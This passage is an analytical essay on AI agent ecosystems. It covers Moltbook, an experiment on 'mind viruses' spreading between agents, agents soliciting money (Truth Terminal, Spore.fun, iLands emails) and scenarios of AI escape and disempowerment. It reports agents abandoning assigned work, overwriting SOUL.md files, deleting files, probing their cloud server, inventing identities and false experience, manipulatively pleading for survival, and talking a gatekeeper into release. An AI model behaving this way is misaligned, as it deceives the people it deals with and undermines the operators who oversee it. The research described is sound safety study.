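Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This makes sense, since attentive owners would probably log in first. But both figures come from the first version, and by the second version the overall share had risen to 54.8%. Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to agents on timers returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. Li reports a 44-hour outage, but the times given for it add up to about 68 hours.

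In the first version, irregular agents were somewhat more likely to post promotional content and to belong to accounts with no followers. Neither pattern held in the second. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement. A cruder analysis of the content may also partly explain the change, but the result leaves the timing method with little independent support.

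The best check would be to leave half of a set of agents on timers, prompt the other half by hand, and see whether the method distinguishes the two groups. Li suggests an experiment of this kind.

Other evidence supports the broader claim that people were heavily involved. Wiz showed that people could pose as agents. Li cites work by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several famous screenshots either traced back to marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 early posts and judged that nobody could reliably tell human writing from the agents' own. That seems the safest assumption about any single post.

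*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a network of over two million registered agents with no human users, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz's findings.

Agents may still have influenced one another. A later study, *The Moltbook Files* (2026), cites research in which agents shifted their posts towards whatever attracted upvotes. Li found that posts matching the site's suggested topics received 4.9 times as many upvotes as others. A topic could therefore spread because people prompted agents to post about it, because the site suggested it or because agents imitated successful posts. Moltbook's public records aren't enough to fully separate these causes.

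### A team of agents with one convert

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how messages spread between agents when no person decides whether to pass them on. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads an agent that adopts it to pass it to others. They planted such messages in one agent and observed the others.

In the first set-up, six agents shared a computer and a list of programming tasks. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send private messages. The other five could write code, run commands and message one another. Each agent had 30 turns. The ideologies were concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans.

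At the end, the researchers told the agents that their conversation was about to be wiped and gave them one last chance to save notes. Another model scored each agent's notes from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an infection only when the score was 3, which meant that the notes clearly advocated the ideology.

This test is demanding, but it measures only what an agent writes down. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to resist the AI welfare message because it saved no notes about it, but the researchers attributed the missing notes mainly to a lack of ability. An agent could also save a striking idea without acting on it later.

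Some agents did act. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents planned software for interpreting whale calls instead of doing their assigned work. Gemini 3 Flash agents that took up AI supremacy wrote propaganda files and tried to make their changes permanent. In one of 20 trials, they also probed the cloud server they were running on. Infected agents often discussed converting or excluding those that hadn't joined.

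The ideologies spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. So much of the spread in the open team came from one agent messaging the others repeatedly, rather than from converted agents persuading others in turn.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second set-up tested whether a message could travel along a chain of agents. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation and paired each newly infected agent with a fresh one. The infected agent kept only its files, including an editable SOUL.md.

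Besides ideologies, they tested messages that asked for one of four actions: advertising a coin in a text file, secretly marking a user's code, deleting files, or installing software from an unknown source. An agent counted as infected if a model judged from its files that it had saved enough of the message to be likely to spread it after waking up again. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent carried out the action. For ideologies, they also asked the agent questions designed to reveal its views.

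All four action messages spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash at fairly steady rates from one meeting to the next. An agent with the message in its SOUL.md infected the next agent 55% of the time. If the message was only in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never mentioned it. About 88% of infected agents had the message in SOUL.md, so the overall rate was close to 50%.

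Messages spread between agents much as they do by word of mouth. If each encounter has a 50% chance of infecting the other agent, an infected agent that meets two others infects one on average, giving a viral coefficient of 1. If each infected agent meets three others, the coefficient is 1.5 and the message spreads rapidly, at least while most agents are still uninfected. An agent's permission to edit SOUL.md therefore matters a great deal, and its operator can withdraw that permission.

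The ideologies often changed as they spread, and the infection rate could stay high even after the original idea had disappeared. A message about AI rights became a general promise to treat the next agent as real. Another, about American dominance, became a note about the agents' dependence on their computer's operating system.

This illustrates Sperber's objection to memes. Agents that retold a message in their own words rebuilt it from ideas that came more readily to them, and the message survived much better when they copied the text exactly. Over 20 meetings, a few altered versions of the action messages spread better than the originals. This is the kind of selection Dawkins had in mind, although the researchers encouraged it by deleting all other files and letting only infected agents continue.

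### Which models resisted

Susceptibility depended on both the model and the message. The table compares four models that the researchers tested in both set-ups.

| Model | AI supremacy message in the coding team | Action messages in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as in Haiku |
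| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |

Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Even when the researchers put an action message in its own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. More capable models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4's results show that capability alone doesn't protect a model. The researchers had also developed the messages against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models may seem more resistant by comparison than they really are.

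Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones. Haiku passed on concern for whales and AI welfare, but none of the harmful ideologies. It could still be led to delete files when the message presented this as helpful, so an agent's resistance to harm depends on how well it recognises harm. A message designed to steal passwords and other secrets failed with Haiku and had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

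Agents with nothing to do or no defined character were easier to infect. Those with programming tasks often focused on the work and didn't pass the message on. A ready-made personality didn't reliably protect an agent, and one playing a pirate accepted the message in pirate language. Agents were more suspicious if they thought they were on a social network.

The strongest protection was a short paragraph at the end of SOUL.md that warned agents about self-spreading ideas and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. In the main tests, it stopped the action messages completely. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean up its files.

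The researchers then tried to develop messages that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 on Haiku, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. All of them relied on an open request to spread, so a message that hid its purpose might do better. For now, defenders have the advantage because an operator can add the warning to thousands of agents at once, while there is no comparable way to protect thousands of people.

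### Looking for the same thing on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March. About half mentioned a single cryptocurrency token, the subject of a long spam campaign, so they excluded those posts. They searched the rest for phrases such as requests to repost a text or change a SOUL.md file, then had a model check the roughly 35,000 matches. This left about 2,000 attempts at propagation by some 400 authors.

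None of the messages had spread far from agent to agent. One post asked agents to post in a particular section of the site and to repeat the invitation in everything they posted afterwards. Seven accounts, which posted at matching intervals and probably belonged to one person, produced most of the resulting activity. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did. The researchers found no sign that these agents had led any others to do the same.

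Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but other activity continued briefly after that agent slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's versions. Fewer than ten of the posts that passed on the command came from other agents. Human owners may also have found the religion's website and told their agents to join.

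The search could find only fairly open attempts, so it could have missed subtle influence. But an experiment supports its result. Researchers built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to develop posts that would spread there. Some posts infected the first agent that read them, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect another. They got a message to spread only with the help of ordinary malware, a program that directly overwrote the agent's SOUL.md.

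Li's figures suggest that agents on Moltbook also have little opportunity to persuade each other, because they seldom hold conversations. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post and not to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated only about 1% of the time. A person who wanted a message everywhere on Moltbook could post it thousands of times instead of relying on agents to spread it.

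### Why consciousness keeps coming up

Consciousness and surviving memory loss came up in many of the messages in the experiments, whatever the messages were meant to promote. Some also used the language of echoes and resonance familiar from the Spiral Personas. An obvious explanation is that these themes help a message spread, so selection favours them.

Talk of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the most successful messages, but also in 96% of the untested ones that the same model had just written, so selection can have added little to the theme. When the researchers removed hints about memory wipes from their request to the model, the figure fell to 53%. Most other models they tried produced similar themes, though Llama 3.3 did not. This looks like what Claidière and colleagues call attraction, because models asked to write something contagious tend to produce the same themes.

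Mystical themes may still help a little. Harmful ideologies usually spread less well after the researchers had them rewritten without the mystical language, perhaps because that language had made them more acceptable. Removing it made less difference to benign ideologies, and some messages without it spread well.

In another test, the researchers took two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, and strengthened an internal pattern associated with the mystical themes. The models then contacted other agents more often. But the pattern may also have included a tendency to spread beliefs, which would produce the same result even if the mystical language had no effect.

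Messages about persistence have a more practical appeal, because an agent whose conversation is about to disappear has a good reason to save notes. This can't explain why the same pattern resembled characters such as an oracle more than a teacher or an assistant. The resemblance could come from stories about machines that fear being switched off, but the researchers leave the question open.

Agents also write about these subjects without anyone trying to spread them. The researchers let six agents talk to each other at length to fill their copy of Moltbook with realistic posts, and the agents soon began writing about consciousness, digital souls and continuity. This weakens Li's reading of the consciousness posts on the real site. A person may well have prompted the first one, but agents could have written many of the thousands that followed without being told to.

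### Whether people and agents fall for the same things

Talk of consciousness and survival appeals to both agents and people, perhaps for different reasons. It gives an agent a reason to save a text, while a person may repost the same text out of pity or fascination. The people who spread Spiral Personas often believed that someone needed their help.

In other respects, people and agents seem to favour different messages. Anti-human posts made up less than half a percent of what appeared on Moltbook before the outage, but they made headlines around the world. Research on urban legends and false news suggests that people tend to pass on what disgusts or frightens them. In the experiments, agents were less willing to adopt harmful ideologies than kind ones. An alarming message could therefore spread well among people but poorly among agents, while a message that agents readily pass on might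 bore people.

The comparison is loose, because sharing a screenshot of a manifesto is different from adopting its aims. A fairer test would give people and agents the same harmless messages, for instance about whales, and ask both to choose which to pass on. If their choices matched, developers could use experiments on agents to predict which personas people will spread. If they didn't, a message that spread through both agents and people would need one kind of appeal for the agent that writes it and another for the person who decides whether to keep that agent running.

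## Agents that ask strangers to pay for their computing

An agent's operator usually pays for its computing, but some agents have asked strangers for the money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X, was the first to become famous for this. In 2024 it asked the investor Marc Andreessen for funding, and he sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

### Truth Terminal and the GOAT coin

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, made Truth Terminal as performance art. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) recounts that its provocative and absurd posts won it a large audience. Truth Terminal promoted a memecoin called GOAT, which later reached a peak value of $1 billion, in December 2024 according to Hu and Rong. That value is the coin's latest price multiplied by the number of coins. Nobody could have withdrawn $1 billion, because the price would have collapsed if the largest holders had all tried to sell.

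Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal secured the bitcoin independently and issued GOAT itself, but people were more involved than this suggests. By most accounts, an anonymous trader created the coin and the account then endorsed it. Ayrey trained the model, gave it the account and has said he checked its posts before they went out. He may not have written the request to Andreessen, but choosing which posts to publish can shape a persona about as much as writing them. The drafts he rejected would be the best evidence of how much he decided.

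Andreessen most likely paid because the request was novel, as hardly any chatbot had publicly asked an investor for money before. If so, later agents that made the same request would probably receive less money.

### Spore.fun and its rules for reproduction

Truth Terminal's success led to ElizaOS, free software for building agents that can post on social media and hold cryptocurrency. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, used ElizaOS to build Spore.fun. They launched it on 25 December 2024 and called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents".

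Each new agent opened an account on X, issued its own memecoin and posted to attract buyers. It paid for its computing with the proceeds. Phala's machines ran the agent in a sealed part of the processor, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program.

If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Software copied its settings, randomly changed some of them, such as how often it posted, and launched one or more offspring with their own coins. An agent that missed the target within a set time, for example 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and leave its remaining money to a common fund. Buyers may have spent far less than $500,000 when an agent reached the target, because a coin's total value is its latest sale price multiplied by the number of coins issued. For example, a billion coins have a total value of $500,000 if the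 latest one sold for a twentieth of a cent.

Hu and Rong studied the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, 16,268 of them replies to other accounts. They also traced the coins' transactions and held two interviews with core developers.

| Generation | Agents | Average offspring per agent in the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
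| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column works like a viral coefficient, and its values were below 1 from the fourth generation on. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its coin had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

### Hype, snipers and repairs

The two second-generation agents were called Adam and Eve. Buyers put large sums into the agents' coins almost as soon as the coins went on sale, too early to have learned much about how either agent behaved. The two agents had identical code, so inherited differences can't explain any difference in how they fared. Hu and Rong conclude that hype affected the agents' success more than any trait in their design.

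One would expect this of memecoins. People who buy one usually hope to sell it at a higher price, so they care less about the agent than about whether others will want the coin. This gives them a financial reason to follow other buyers, which should make social proof stronger than in the music market, where visitors gained nothing by downloading a popular song. A change in fashion also affects every agent at once, whatever its settings. Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter", which could explain much of the decline in the later generations.

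Traders known as snipers, some of them people and some automated programs, did even more damage. They watched the public wallets that paid for each launch and bought the first and cheapest coins the moment they appeared. Ordinary buyers then had little reason to buy, which left the new agent with no income. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" in this way. They presumably mean the first attempts to launch offspring, since the original agent survived.

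The developers hurriedly rewrote the launch procedure so that a parent agent spread its money across seven trial coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt honest buyers of the other six, and some complained that the project was cheating them. The developers then switched to launching trial coins one at a time, dropping any with suspicious early buying, and announcing a coin's address only when its buyers looked genuine.

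A developer had proposed letting the public contribute to the settings of future offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, not to any intention. In response to these posts, Tong also chose new rules for later generations, with a harsh regime for Adam's line that gave no protection from snipers and a cooperative one for Eve's.

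Within about four months, the developers had intervened at least three times in ways that affected which agents could survive. They also had a switch that could end any agent. X had a similar power, because it limits how often accounts can post and can suspend those it considers manipulative. The project's rule that only AI may create AI describes the copying software fairly well, but not the project as a whole.

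### Whether Spore.fun selected for appeal

People's choices decided which agents reproduced. Darwinian selection for appeal would also require that the agents' inherited features affected how willing people were to buy the coins.

Spore.fun let agents pass settings to their offspring, but there is no good evidence that the inherited settings made a difference. There were only 14 agents, and both the market and the rules changed between generations. Some of the agents' most distinctive behaviour also came from their audience. Hostile users found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent stored it in memory and began to use it. An offspring that copied its parent's settings would not necessarily inherit this behaviour.

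A better test would be to launch agents in pairs on the same day and under the same rules, one with settings inherited from a successful parent and the other with random settings. If the agents with inherited settings reached $500,000 more often across several hundred pairs, that would suggest that success can be inherited, as selection requires. Even then, the settings might appeal to speculators rather than to people who liked the agent or wanted it to survive.

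Phala also stood to gain whichever agents won, because all of them rented its machines. That gave the company a reason to keep the experiment going when snipers threatened to end it.

### The iLands emails

In the summer of 2026, agents began to ask for money by email. Many of these agents came from iLands, an app that the start-up PawLogic launched in late July. Its users create agents that can look for paid work. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks.

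One appeal came from an agent called Yun, which had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. In 26 days, nobody had ordered the service it advertised. Yun wrote that it ran on "an internal token budget that drains with every action", meaning an allowance of computing, and that this made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture appeared to show a child of about eleven or twelve. Tangermann thought the picture and the message together suggested that a child would be unplugged if nobody paid.

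Most of the emails offered something in return. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith describes more than a dozen in three days, mostly offering to do his research for about $25. One agent began by correcting a poem on his website's error page, which repeats a myth about how the 404 error got its name. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers of a $20 fact-check, descriptions of street-view images and, for a fee, an explanation of what an agent is. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes an agent trying to advertise a Dungeons & Dragons adventure about a hill of singing mushrooms.

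Few recipients had any use for these services, so the emails relied heavily on curiosity or sympathy. They caused a lot of irritation instead. Smith was insulted that software was competing for work he needed himself.

The emails may have helped the platform even if they earned the agents nothing. They came from an iLands address, and many named iLands in the text, so every email advertised the service, as the line at the bottom of each Hotmail message once did. Several also led to press articles. Comparing sign-ups in the weeks before and after those articles would show whether the publicity brought in users or only put people off.

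### Why consciousness researchers received so many

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reported on 2 September that several agents had written to researchers about consciousness. A week later, Jeff Sebo of New York University, who studies the possible moral status of AI, began receiving emails from iLands agents. He told Koebler that about 40 had arrived within a week, some less than half an hour apart. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research. In a few, the agents only asked questions, such as what he thought about AI and embodiment, but in most they asked for a donation or paid work.

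Cameron Berg, an alignment researcher, received an email in which an AI agent called "whether a welfare researcher will pay an agent for honest work" an open question in his field. Tangermann quotes Berg calling it the first manipulative email he had received from an AI.

These researchers take seriously the idea that an AI's interests might matter, so they are plausible targets for an appeal to sympathy. But the agents may have picked them only because their names came up in a search. An agent that searches for people interested in AI agents will find a short list of names, and forty agents built on similar models will probably find the same list. Each may then have written a single email without knowing that 39 others were doing the same. If the agents were looking for sympathetic people, researchers who publicly doubt that AI can be conscious should have received far fewer requests than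 equally prominent researchers who don't.

### What PawLogic designed

The agents were short of tokens because reasoning, writing messages and using tools all consume them, according to PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026). An agent that runs out becomes dormant, but the company keeps the agent's memories and possessions. The pleas for survival therefore exaggerate the danger, because a dormant agent could presumably start again if somebody paid.

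PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to both Sebo and Berg. Tang wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails Sebo received, and that no one had specified the recipient or framing of the email to Berg. This may well be true, and it fits the lack of coordination. But PawLogic charged agents tokens for every action, let them earn tokens from people and gave them the means to send email, so it didn't need to tell any agent to ask for money.

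In response to the complaints, the company added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed, and promised to review limits on how many emails agents could send and how many agents could contact the same person. Some activity apparently continued. On 12 October, an account that seems to belong to an iLands agent published *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), which found that the spam story held up but that the number of emails kept changing.

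Appeals to other agents seem to have gone better. According to a PawLogic press release, agents in a three-week trial formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled tokens to rescue members about to run out. When the platform limited daily transfers, the group began recording who owed what. Other agents spent tokens on virtual candles for an agent that had gone dormant, which did nothing to revive it. The company says it scripted none of this. The press release is an advertisement and gives no totals, so these may be a few striking cases from a large number of agents. Such gifts only move tokens between agents, so they can keep one running longer but can't pay for the whole population.

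The design could eventually select for pleas that earn money. Agents on iLands save methods that worked as reusable skills, and PawLogic plans to train the underlying model on records of what the agents did and what people paid for. If sad emails earned money, the agents would keep writing them, and training might spread the habit to every agent on the platform. Payments could then shape the model much as thumbs-up ratings shape a chatbot. So far, the emails seem to have had little success to learn from.

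### Agents with other instructions

An agent called Tenner emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier but did not ask him for money. Its operator had given it a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. It was not allowed to use the operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. In September 2026, Schneier published the email and one from another agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

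Tenner reported that nobody had checked its identity in twenty hours, because other barriers had stopped it first. Sites rejected its server's address or required it to pass tests meant to keep out bots. Payment services would have taken two days to release any earnings. One market for AI agents required a stake of $13.27 to compete for a prize of $10.50. The email presented these findings under the words "No ask". Schneier shared them with his readers, an audience the agent might not have reached by asking for $5.25.

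One reader wondered whether people were pretending to be agents. Schneier replied that this was possible, but that both emails read as if AI had written them. As on Moltbook, the style of a text can suggest that an AI wrote it, but it is weaker evidence of who decided to send it.

Tenner also complained that websites treat a bot that announces itself no better than one that hides. The same may be true of emails. The agents that wrote to Futurism said in the subject line that they were AI, which made them easy to filter out. If hiding brings in more money, the agents that earn enough to survive will tend to be those that hide what they are, unless their operators forbid it, as Tenner's did.

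An agent can bother strangers even when its survival is not at stake. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) investigated an email that a Claude agent sent to Pike, a well-known programmer, on Christmas Day 2025. The email thanked him for his work, and he was furious. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives agents goals and lets them pursue these online. That day's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Earlier in the project, Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, often to addresses they had made up.

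Sage responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited email, and its co-creator reported that they were complying. Willison pointed out that an instruction was necessary because an agent with unrestricted access to a browser could open another email account if it lost the first.

### Chopra's earn-or-die test

In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Paras Chopra describes testing how agents behave when someone openly threatens them. He told two agents to make money "by any means necessary". Every $100 they deposited would buy another million tokens, and if they ran out of tokens, they would die. The prompt came from a scenario about self-funding agents.

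Another language model simulated both agents' searches, web pages and emails and kept the results consistent from one step to the next, so neither agent used the real internet. The two agents had the same tools and no money. Chopra told one that it had 10,000 tokens left and the other that it had a million.

The agent with 10,000 tokens kept track of its budget, gave up on slow ways of earning and repeatedly reminded itself to stay within the law. It finished with no money, writing that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens" than break verification systems. The agent with a million tokens looked at more options and behaved worse. When a site asked for its real identity, it made up a name, a birthday, an address and a phone number. It also applied for a $120 job by claiming experience it didn't have. By the time it reached Chopra's limit of 50 turns, it had submitted five answers for a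 possible $10 tip, and none had been approved.

With one run for each budget, the difference in honesty could easily be due to chance. The second agent also ran longer, so it had more opportunities to cheat. Chopra calls the study exploratory and has published the full records.

Both agents also correctly suspected within a few turns that their world was a simulation. An agent that thinks no real person will read a form may lie more readily than it would to a real employer. It may also behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing it. When Chopra added a line saying that the environment was real, the agent in that run became more suspicious. The threat of death may have revealed the test, since few ordinary instructions contain such a threat.

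In Chopra's summary, the agents look for work rather than beg. In an earlier trial run, one agent emailed website owners to offer a $75 audit. This hints that a threat alone doesn't lead agents to plead, but two runs are too few to establish it. A stronger experiment would run the same task hundreds of times with and without the threat, and count how often the agents' messages mentioned being shut down. Less dramatic wording, such as a notice that the budget ends on Friday, might make the agents less suspicious.

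### What the agents earned and who set the goal

Several agents, or people writing in their names, have published their accounts.

| Agent | What made it depend on income | Time | Reported income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sami | Researchers gave it a limited budget and told it to "live freely" | 79 days | $50 |
| Olivia | Its job was to make and sell products for programmers | 10 weeks | $54 |
| Kai | An anonymous friend gave it a server and about $10 and told it to survive | 12 days | $0 |
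| Kudzu | Its operator told it to earn money | – | $0 |

The AI agent Kudzu emailed 404 Media a link to a blog post in which it said its operator had spent $147.17 on its computing. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes the email as long and senseless. Another agent, Kai, was supposed to cover its own costs or eventually shut down. It reported its result in *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026).

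Sami's case is the best documented. In *$600 to Live*, sami openlife (2026) writes that it started on 27 March 2026 with $600, meant to last 30 days, and would shut down when the money ran out. Sami appears to be part of a project that *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes as artificial life in the open world. The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks, with a "budget-based metabolism" meant to make the agents value staying in operation.

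In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), the agent reports that its only income came from one client, for whom it built a bot in its second week. Two writing sites then blocked its accounts, a third limited how often it could post, and it found no work on two markets for agents. It asked readers to buy a $5 collection of essays or share its articles.

The $2,370 figure equals 79 days at $30 a day, so it looks like an allowance rather than a measured bill. *the paper got rejected here is what it cost* (sami, 2026) gives the same total for day 75. But if the total is roughly right, somebody supplied about $1,720 beyond the original $600 and the $50 the agent earned. The agent did not shut down when its first budget should have run out, because the people who started it kept paying. They may have paid to finish the study, not because the appeals moved them.

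Olivia's $54 came from two sales of a $27 set of files for programmers, made through ordinary marketing. According to Olivia (2026), in *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54*, both customers had read an article and looked at the public code before buying. Together, these four agents reported $104 in income, all from sales.

Public accounts like these may leave out successful agents whose operators prefer to stay quiet. iLands' records of outside payments would be better evidence. But the poor response to pleading fits the experiments on companion apps, where pleas also gained little and put people off. A stranger has even less reason to respond, because they have no shared history with the agent and may have received 39 similar emails.

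Cheaper models could make very low success rates profitable. If an email costs five cents to research and write, and each success brings in $25, an agent covers the cost of its emails when one in 500 works. At half a cent per email, one in 5,000 is enough. The agent would still have to pay for everything else it does, and each email that annoys people makes it more likely that its messages will be filtered or blocked.

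People gave all of these agents the goal of staying in operation. Spore.fun's developers wrote it into the rules, and PawLogic and the OpenLife researchers built it into a budget. The operators of Kai and Kudzu told their agents to survive or earn money. Ayrey's part in Truth Terminal's request is less clear, but he controlled the account it came from.

There is no good evidence that any of these agents has its own goal of surviving. Sami refused to replace its name with human names on a paper, although it wrote that it lost a place at a conference as a result. An agent that cared about survival above all would probably have agreed to the change to reach a wider audience. It would be more worrying if an agent with secure funding still asked strangers for money, or if an agent hid its income from its operator.

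The largest sums came from a rich investor who was interested in a novelty and from speculators who hoped to profit. The $114,072 in the wallet of Spore.fun's original agent would keep Sami running for more than ten years at $30 a day.

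## Whether spread by appeal could become a catastrophe

Most of the agents that asked strangers for money earned little or nothing, and GPT-4o's supporters won it only about six more months in ChatGPT. Gains of this size are no danger to society. The argument that they could become one has four steps:

1. Agents gain money, computing power and permissions because people find them appealing.
2. Selection, or deliberate planning by companies or agents, makes them more appealing.
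3. The gains reach a point where nobody can take them back.
4. Agents with harmful aims use what they have gained.

A catastrophe here means harm to a whole society, or to humanity, that people can't undo. A wave of fraud or spam would be harmful but wouldn't qualify.

All four steps have to hold, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. At 50% per step it is about 6%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why each step is worth testing separately.

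### Talking a gatekeeper round

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought an AI would be safe in a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. He thought an AI much cleverer than a human would persuade its makers to let it out, and offered to test this with a game. He played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who decided whether to release it. They exchanged messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would receive $10 for holding out in the first game and $20 in the second.

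Both gatekeepers let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games for larger stakes. He won the first and lost the next two. The players kept their conversations secret. He won three of the five games in total, and his description of the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" is fair.

The games show that people can be wrong about what might persuade them. They show much less about a real release, because the gatekeepers knew that no AI would escape. The rules also required the gatekeeper to keep talking, whereas someone who gets an email from a begging agent can delete it. A later player who won twice, according to *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, advises gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI or the person playing it. This suggests that pity can help where argument fails, though it is only one player's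 opinion.

Spread by appeal requires much less of each person than Yudkowsky's game did, because nobody has to release a dangerous AI in one conversation. If a million people come across an agent and one in 10,000 is willing to pay for it, the agent has 100 supporters, and the other 999,900 people don't stop it by refusing.

### Agents that are hard to switch off

An agent can spread without being a brilliant talker if selection favors it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies will adopt whichever agents best help them compete with their rivals. The agents that stay in use will tend to have traits that keep them in use, and some of those traits may be bad for people.

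Hendrycks argues that an AI built tightly into daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off, because switching it off would be a nuisance. An agent could also survive by seeming more useful than it is, by making its operator depend on it for income or wellbeing, or by taking on human traits that arouse compassion. Hendrycks suggests that compassion might eventually lead governments to give AIs a right not to be switched off. He calls such agents "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

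His version of selection requires only that new agents resemble the successful ones before them, as they do when a company reuses its training data or imitates a rival's popular feature. This condition is easy to meet, but it also leaves more room for human judgement than exact copying would, because a company that imitates a rival can see what it is copying and leave out the harmful parts.

One of Hendrycks's examples even suggests that selection can work in users' favour. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a large advantage by stopping Windows users from removing it, but people abandoned it because it was slow, unstable and insecure. However, users may find it much harder to recognise bad advice from an agent than a page that fails to load.

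### A culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to keep running. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers would therefore eventually run short of them.

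If AI systems can write, spread and choose between ideas, that limit weakens, and a harmful ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. The reasoning is similar to the earlier discussion of virulence in personas, but Kulveit and colleagues apply it to a whole society. They also expect cultural change to speed up, which would leave people less time to learn to recognise new kinds of manipulation.

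Appeal helps start this process. Few people can get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, but AI can supply something like them at any hour. Each person may have a good reason to accept this from AI. Once many do, those who refuse may find it hard to take part in social life.

The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, could take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. They also report that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this behavior, so the persona spread widely without getting beyond the companies' control.

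*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. This is a problem for any version in which society collapses, because data centres need power stations, chip factories and working supply chains. The objection matters less if the economy keeps growing while people lose their influence over it, a milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

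### How much AI can change opinions

The best evidence on what AI can get from people by talking to them comes from persuasion experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, a model told only to be persuasive shifted ratings by 8.3 points on average, and one told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6.

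Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a second team compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on how the AI had won narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

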